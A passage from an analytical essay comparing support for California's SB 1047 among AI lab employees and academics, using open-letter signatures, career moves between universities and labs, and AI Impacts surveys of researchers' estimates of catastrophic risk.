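| Employees' letter | for | at least 1 | not reported | at least 37 | 113 to 120 |
| University of California researchers' statement | against | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Veto letter | against | 9 | 8 | 5 | about 224 |

At OpenAI, 15 current employees are known to have signed in support of SB 1047 and one against it. Opinion among staff may have been more evenly split than this. OpenAI was already lobbying against the bill, so an employee who agreed with the company had little reason to write to the governor as well. The veto letter also seems to have circulated mainly among start-ups and their investors, and many OpenAI employees may never have seen it.

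The professors' numbers have a similar problem. More than three times as many professors signed the academics' letter as signed the veto letter, but academic opponents had their own statement. A Berkeley professor who had signed that statement in August might not have bothered to add her name to the list of founders on the veto letter in September.

### Fears for open models

The academic opponents mostly feared for their own research. Few universities can afford to spend $100 million training a model, so their researchers study models whose weights a company has published. If the bill led companies to stop publishing weights, as Nick Moran also feared, researchers, including those who study safety, would have fewer models to study.

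Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, made this argument in a message beside his signature on the veto letter. He thought the bill would "kill" open-source development, which he considered essential to AI research "including work on AI safety". Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used almost the same words in his message, so one may have copied the other. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and not frighten people away from releasing models. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, worried that the bill would divert university resources from teaching and research.

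Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whom Newsom later asked to help develop new safeguards, took the danger seriously. In the commentary CalChamber quoted, she called the bill "well-meaning" but complained that it failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". She also feared that a required "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, because someone could delete the program they depended on. Pillay and Booth reported that Wiener had already amended the bill so that developers did not need to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. That amendment could have resolved Li's objection without changing her view of how dangerous AI is.

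Li also had a business interest, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her $1 billion start-up. This is a reason to be cautious about her argument, but academics with no known stake in the outcome also feared that open models would suffer.

The academics who supported the bill, many of whom work with open models every day, accepted that it might make developers more careful about releasing one. They thought this caution was reasonable because nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. In their view, liability would deter a release only if the risks were real and unreasonable. The two sides therefore disagreed about how companies would respond to liability and how much research would suffer, and neither question depends much on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

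Some opponents of the bill doubted the danger. The University of California researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", and considered forecasts of AI risk unscientific. Signing their statement is therefore some evidence of scepticism, although a signatory could think the forecasts are poor and still worry about dangers they might miss. About ten of the roughly 75 messages on the veto letter also dismiss the danger, including one from a software engineer who predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". None of the three listed professors who left messages dismissed it.

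LeCun is the clearest case of an opponent who was not worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his public estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe as below 0.01%. By contrast, Zachary Kallenborn, an adjunct fellow at a Washington think tank, signed the same letter and wrote that AI risks "are worth worry" but that experts should understand them better before the state regulates.

### Why the two groups' totals are not comparable

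The academics' letter had 81 signers and the employees' letter about 120, but the pool of eligible signers is harder to define for the academics. A lab has a payroll, so an outsider can at least guess how many employees could have signed. "Academic researchers" could mean everyone at a university who studies AI, or academics in any field. The 81 signers include a doctoral student in civil engineering and people in Italy, Israel and Australia.

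The comparison depends on which academics are counted. Suppose that 15,000 university researchers worldwide work on AI, 3,000 of them in California. The 81 signers would be about 0.5% of the worldwide total, ignoring that some signers work in other fields. The 36 signers at universities in California would be 1.2% of the researchers there. OpenAI's rate on the employees' letter was 0.9%, so academics seem less willing than OpenAI's staff to support the bill if researchers worldwide are counted, but more willing if only those in California are.

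Professors also risked less by signing than lab staff did, and doctoral students fell in between. Students who hoped to work at a lab that opposed the bill might have worried that a recruiter would find their names on the letter, though at least some students who signed later got jobs at such labs.

### People who belonged to both groups

Several people who signed as academics in 2023 or 2024 signed *Pacing the Frontier* as lab employees in 2026. The table matches names on the academics' letter and the Center for AI Safety's list with akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list.

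| Signer | Earlier signature | Position given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Carroll | SB 1047, as a doctoral student at Berkeley | Misalignment preparedness, OpenAI |
| Erik Jenner | SB 1047, as a doctoral student at Berkeley | Research scientist, Google |
| Joshua Engels | SB 1047, as a doctoral student at MIT | Research scientist, Google |
| Felix Binder | SB 1047, as a doctoral student at UC San Diego | AI research scientist, Meta |
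| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | SB 1047, as a doctoral student at Cambridge | Anthropic |
| Anca Dragan | Extinction statement, as an associate professor at Berkeley | Vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Google |
| Dawn Song | Extinction statement, as a professor at Berkeley | Vice-president for AI research, Meta |

Matching names don't prove that two signers are the same person, but most of these names are unusual and the careers fit. Nikolaus Howe, a doctoral student at Montreal who signed the academics' letter, is probably the Niki Howe who signed from Meta. Michael K. Cohen, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, might be the Michael Cohen at Anthropic, but the name is too common to tell.

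Five of the 37 doctoral students, or about 14%, had joined a frontier lab and signed the 2026 statement within two years. The number who joined a lab is probably higher, because this method misses anyone who joined but signed anonymously or not at all.

These moves make it misleading to treat academics and lab employees as two separate camps. Song and Dragan each signed both the 2023 and 2026 lists, first as professors and then as lab staff. If someone had compared the academics of 2024 with the lab staff of 2026 and found similar opinions, part of the similarity would come from Carroll, Jenner and others who were in both groups. Some people have belonged to both groups at the same time, such as Samuel Bowman in 2023 and LeCun, who could have signed the veto letter under either of his titles.

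None of the five lab employees or eight students who signed the veto letter signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. One would expect this if they were less worried than the supporters of SB 1047, but 13 people are too few to show that, and most employees of these companies didn't sign either.

### Do labs hire worried people or make them worried?

If lab staff are more worried than other AI researchers, it could be because people who are already worried seek jobs at the labs, for example to work on safety, or because people become worried once they work with the most capable models.

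The cases in the table support the first explanation, because these people's concern did not come from working at a lab. Dragan and Song publicly treated extinction as a serious risk while they were professors. Carroll, who wrote in 2026 that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, had supported SB 1047 as a student.

However, a search for people who signed both an early and a late letter can only find those who were concerned both times. The table would omit a student who ignored SB 1047 in 2024 and became alarmed after a year at Google, as well as one who supported the bill and then stopped worrying at Meta. It shows that labs hired some people who were already worried, but not how often a job there changed someone's mind.

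Hiring alone can produce large differences between companies in how many staff are worried about AI, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new researchers, 300 (30%) are worried. One lab attracts worried people and hires 20% of them but only 10% of the others. It takes on 60 worried researchers and 70 others, so about 46% of its new staff are worried. A second lab also hires 10% of the others, but most worried people avoid it and it hires only 5% of them. It takes on 15 worried researchers and 70 others, so about 18% of its new staff are worried.

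Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both companies build some of the most capable models in the world, so his account suggests that the difference comes from the people each company hires or what colleagues tell each other, rather than from working with such models. However, this is one person's impression, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

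There is also some evidence that events at work affect people's views of AI risk. In a comment on the 2026 statement, Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, said the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. He thought the world needed much better coordination to avoid catastrophic harm. But he did not say how worried he had been three years earlier, and people outside the labs could see much of the same progress.

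Working at a lab could also make people less worried. They may come to trust colleagues who work on safety, or prefer not to believe that their well-paid work is dangerous. The most worried may leave, as Coxon did. To separate these effects, researchers would have to survey doctoral students before they choose a job and again two years later. If worry had increased more among those who joined labs than among those who stayed at universities, working at the labs would be the likely reason. If the gap between the two groups already existed in the first survey and had not grown, the labs would be attracting people who were already worried.

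### What surveys of researchers add

Unlike an open letter, an anonymous survey doesn't require anyone to defend an answer in public, and its organisers know how many people they invited. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

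AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. On the general question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

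Concern is thus far more common among AI researchers than signatures on letters would suggest, at least among those who answered. Researchers who are concerned also do not all favor the same policy. When asked which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose slower than today, 34% chose faster and 29% chose the current speed. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was among the 51% who gave catastrophe a chance of at least 10%, that leaves 17% of researchers who saw a substantial risk but did not want to slow down. This calculation is rough, since some researchers may not have answered both questions. Still, it supports the view that the academic opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about the remedy, and not necessarily about the danger.

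Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey replied, which is the survey's main weakness. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 1,489 people answered the questions about extinction. About 760 of them gave a chance of at least 10%. If everyone else invited thought the chance was lower, only about 4% of those invited would put it that high. That assumption is extreme, but the 4% is a minimum of the same kind as a signature rate.

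People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a main question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate of the risk was 50.5% and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The wording and the date also differed, but the paper lists self-selection as one likely cause. Most people who attend an event about existential risk, like most who sign a letter about it, already care about the subject.

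AI Impacts' results do not show whether lab staff are more worried than academics. Portfolio gives no separate figures for industry and universities. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier labs are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the six venues it sampled. AI Impacts could fix this by also inviting lab staff who do not publish and reporting their answers separately.

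The only direct comparison so far is between individuals who have given figures in public. International Business Times reported in September 2026 that Hinton thought a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the same risk at more than 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 20% from Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, though the people on its list did not all have the same outcome in mind. These two academics and two lab employees gave similar estimates. LeCun, who was both an academic and a lab employee, gave one at least a thousand times lower.
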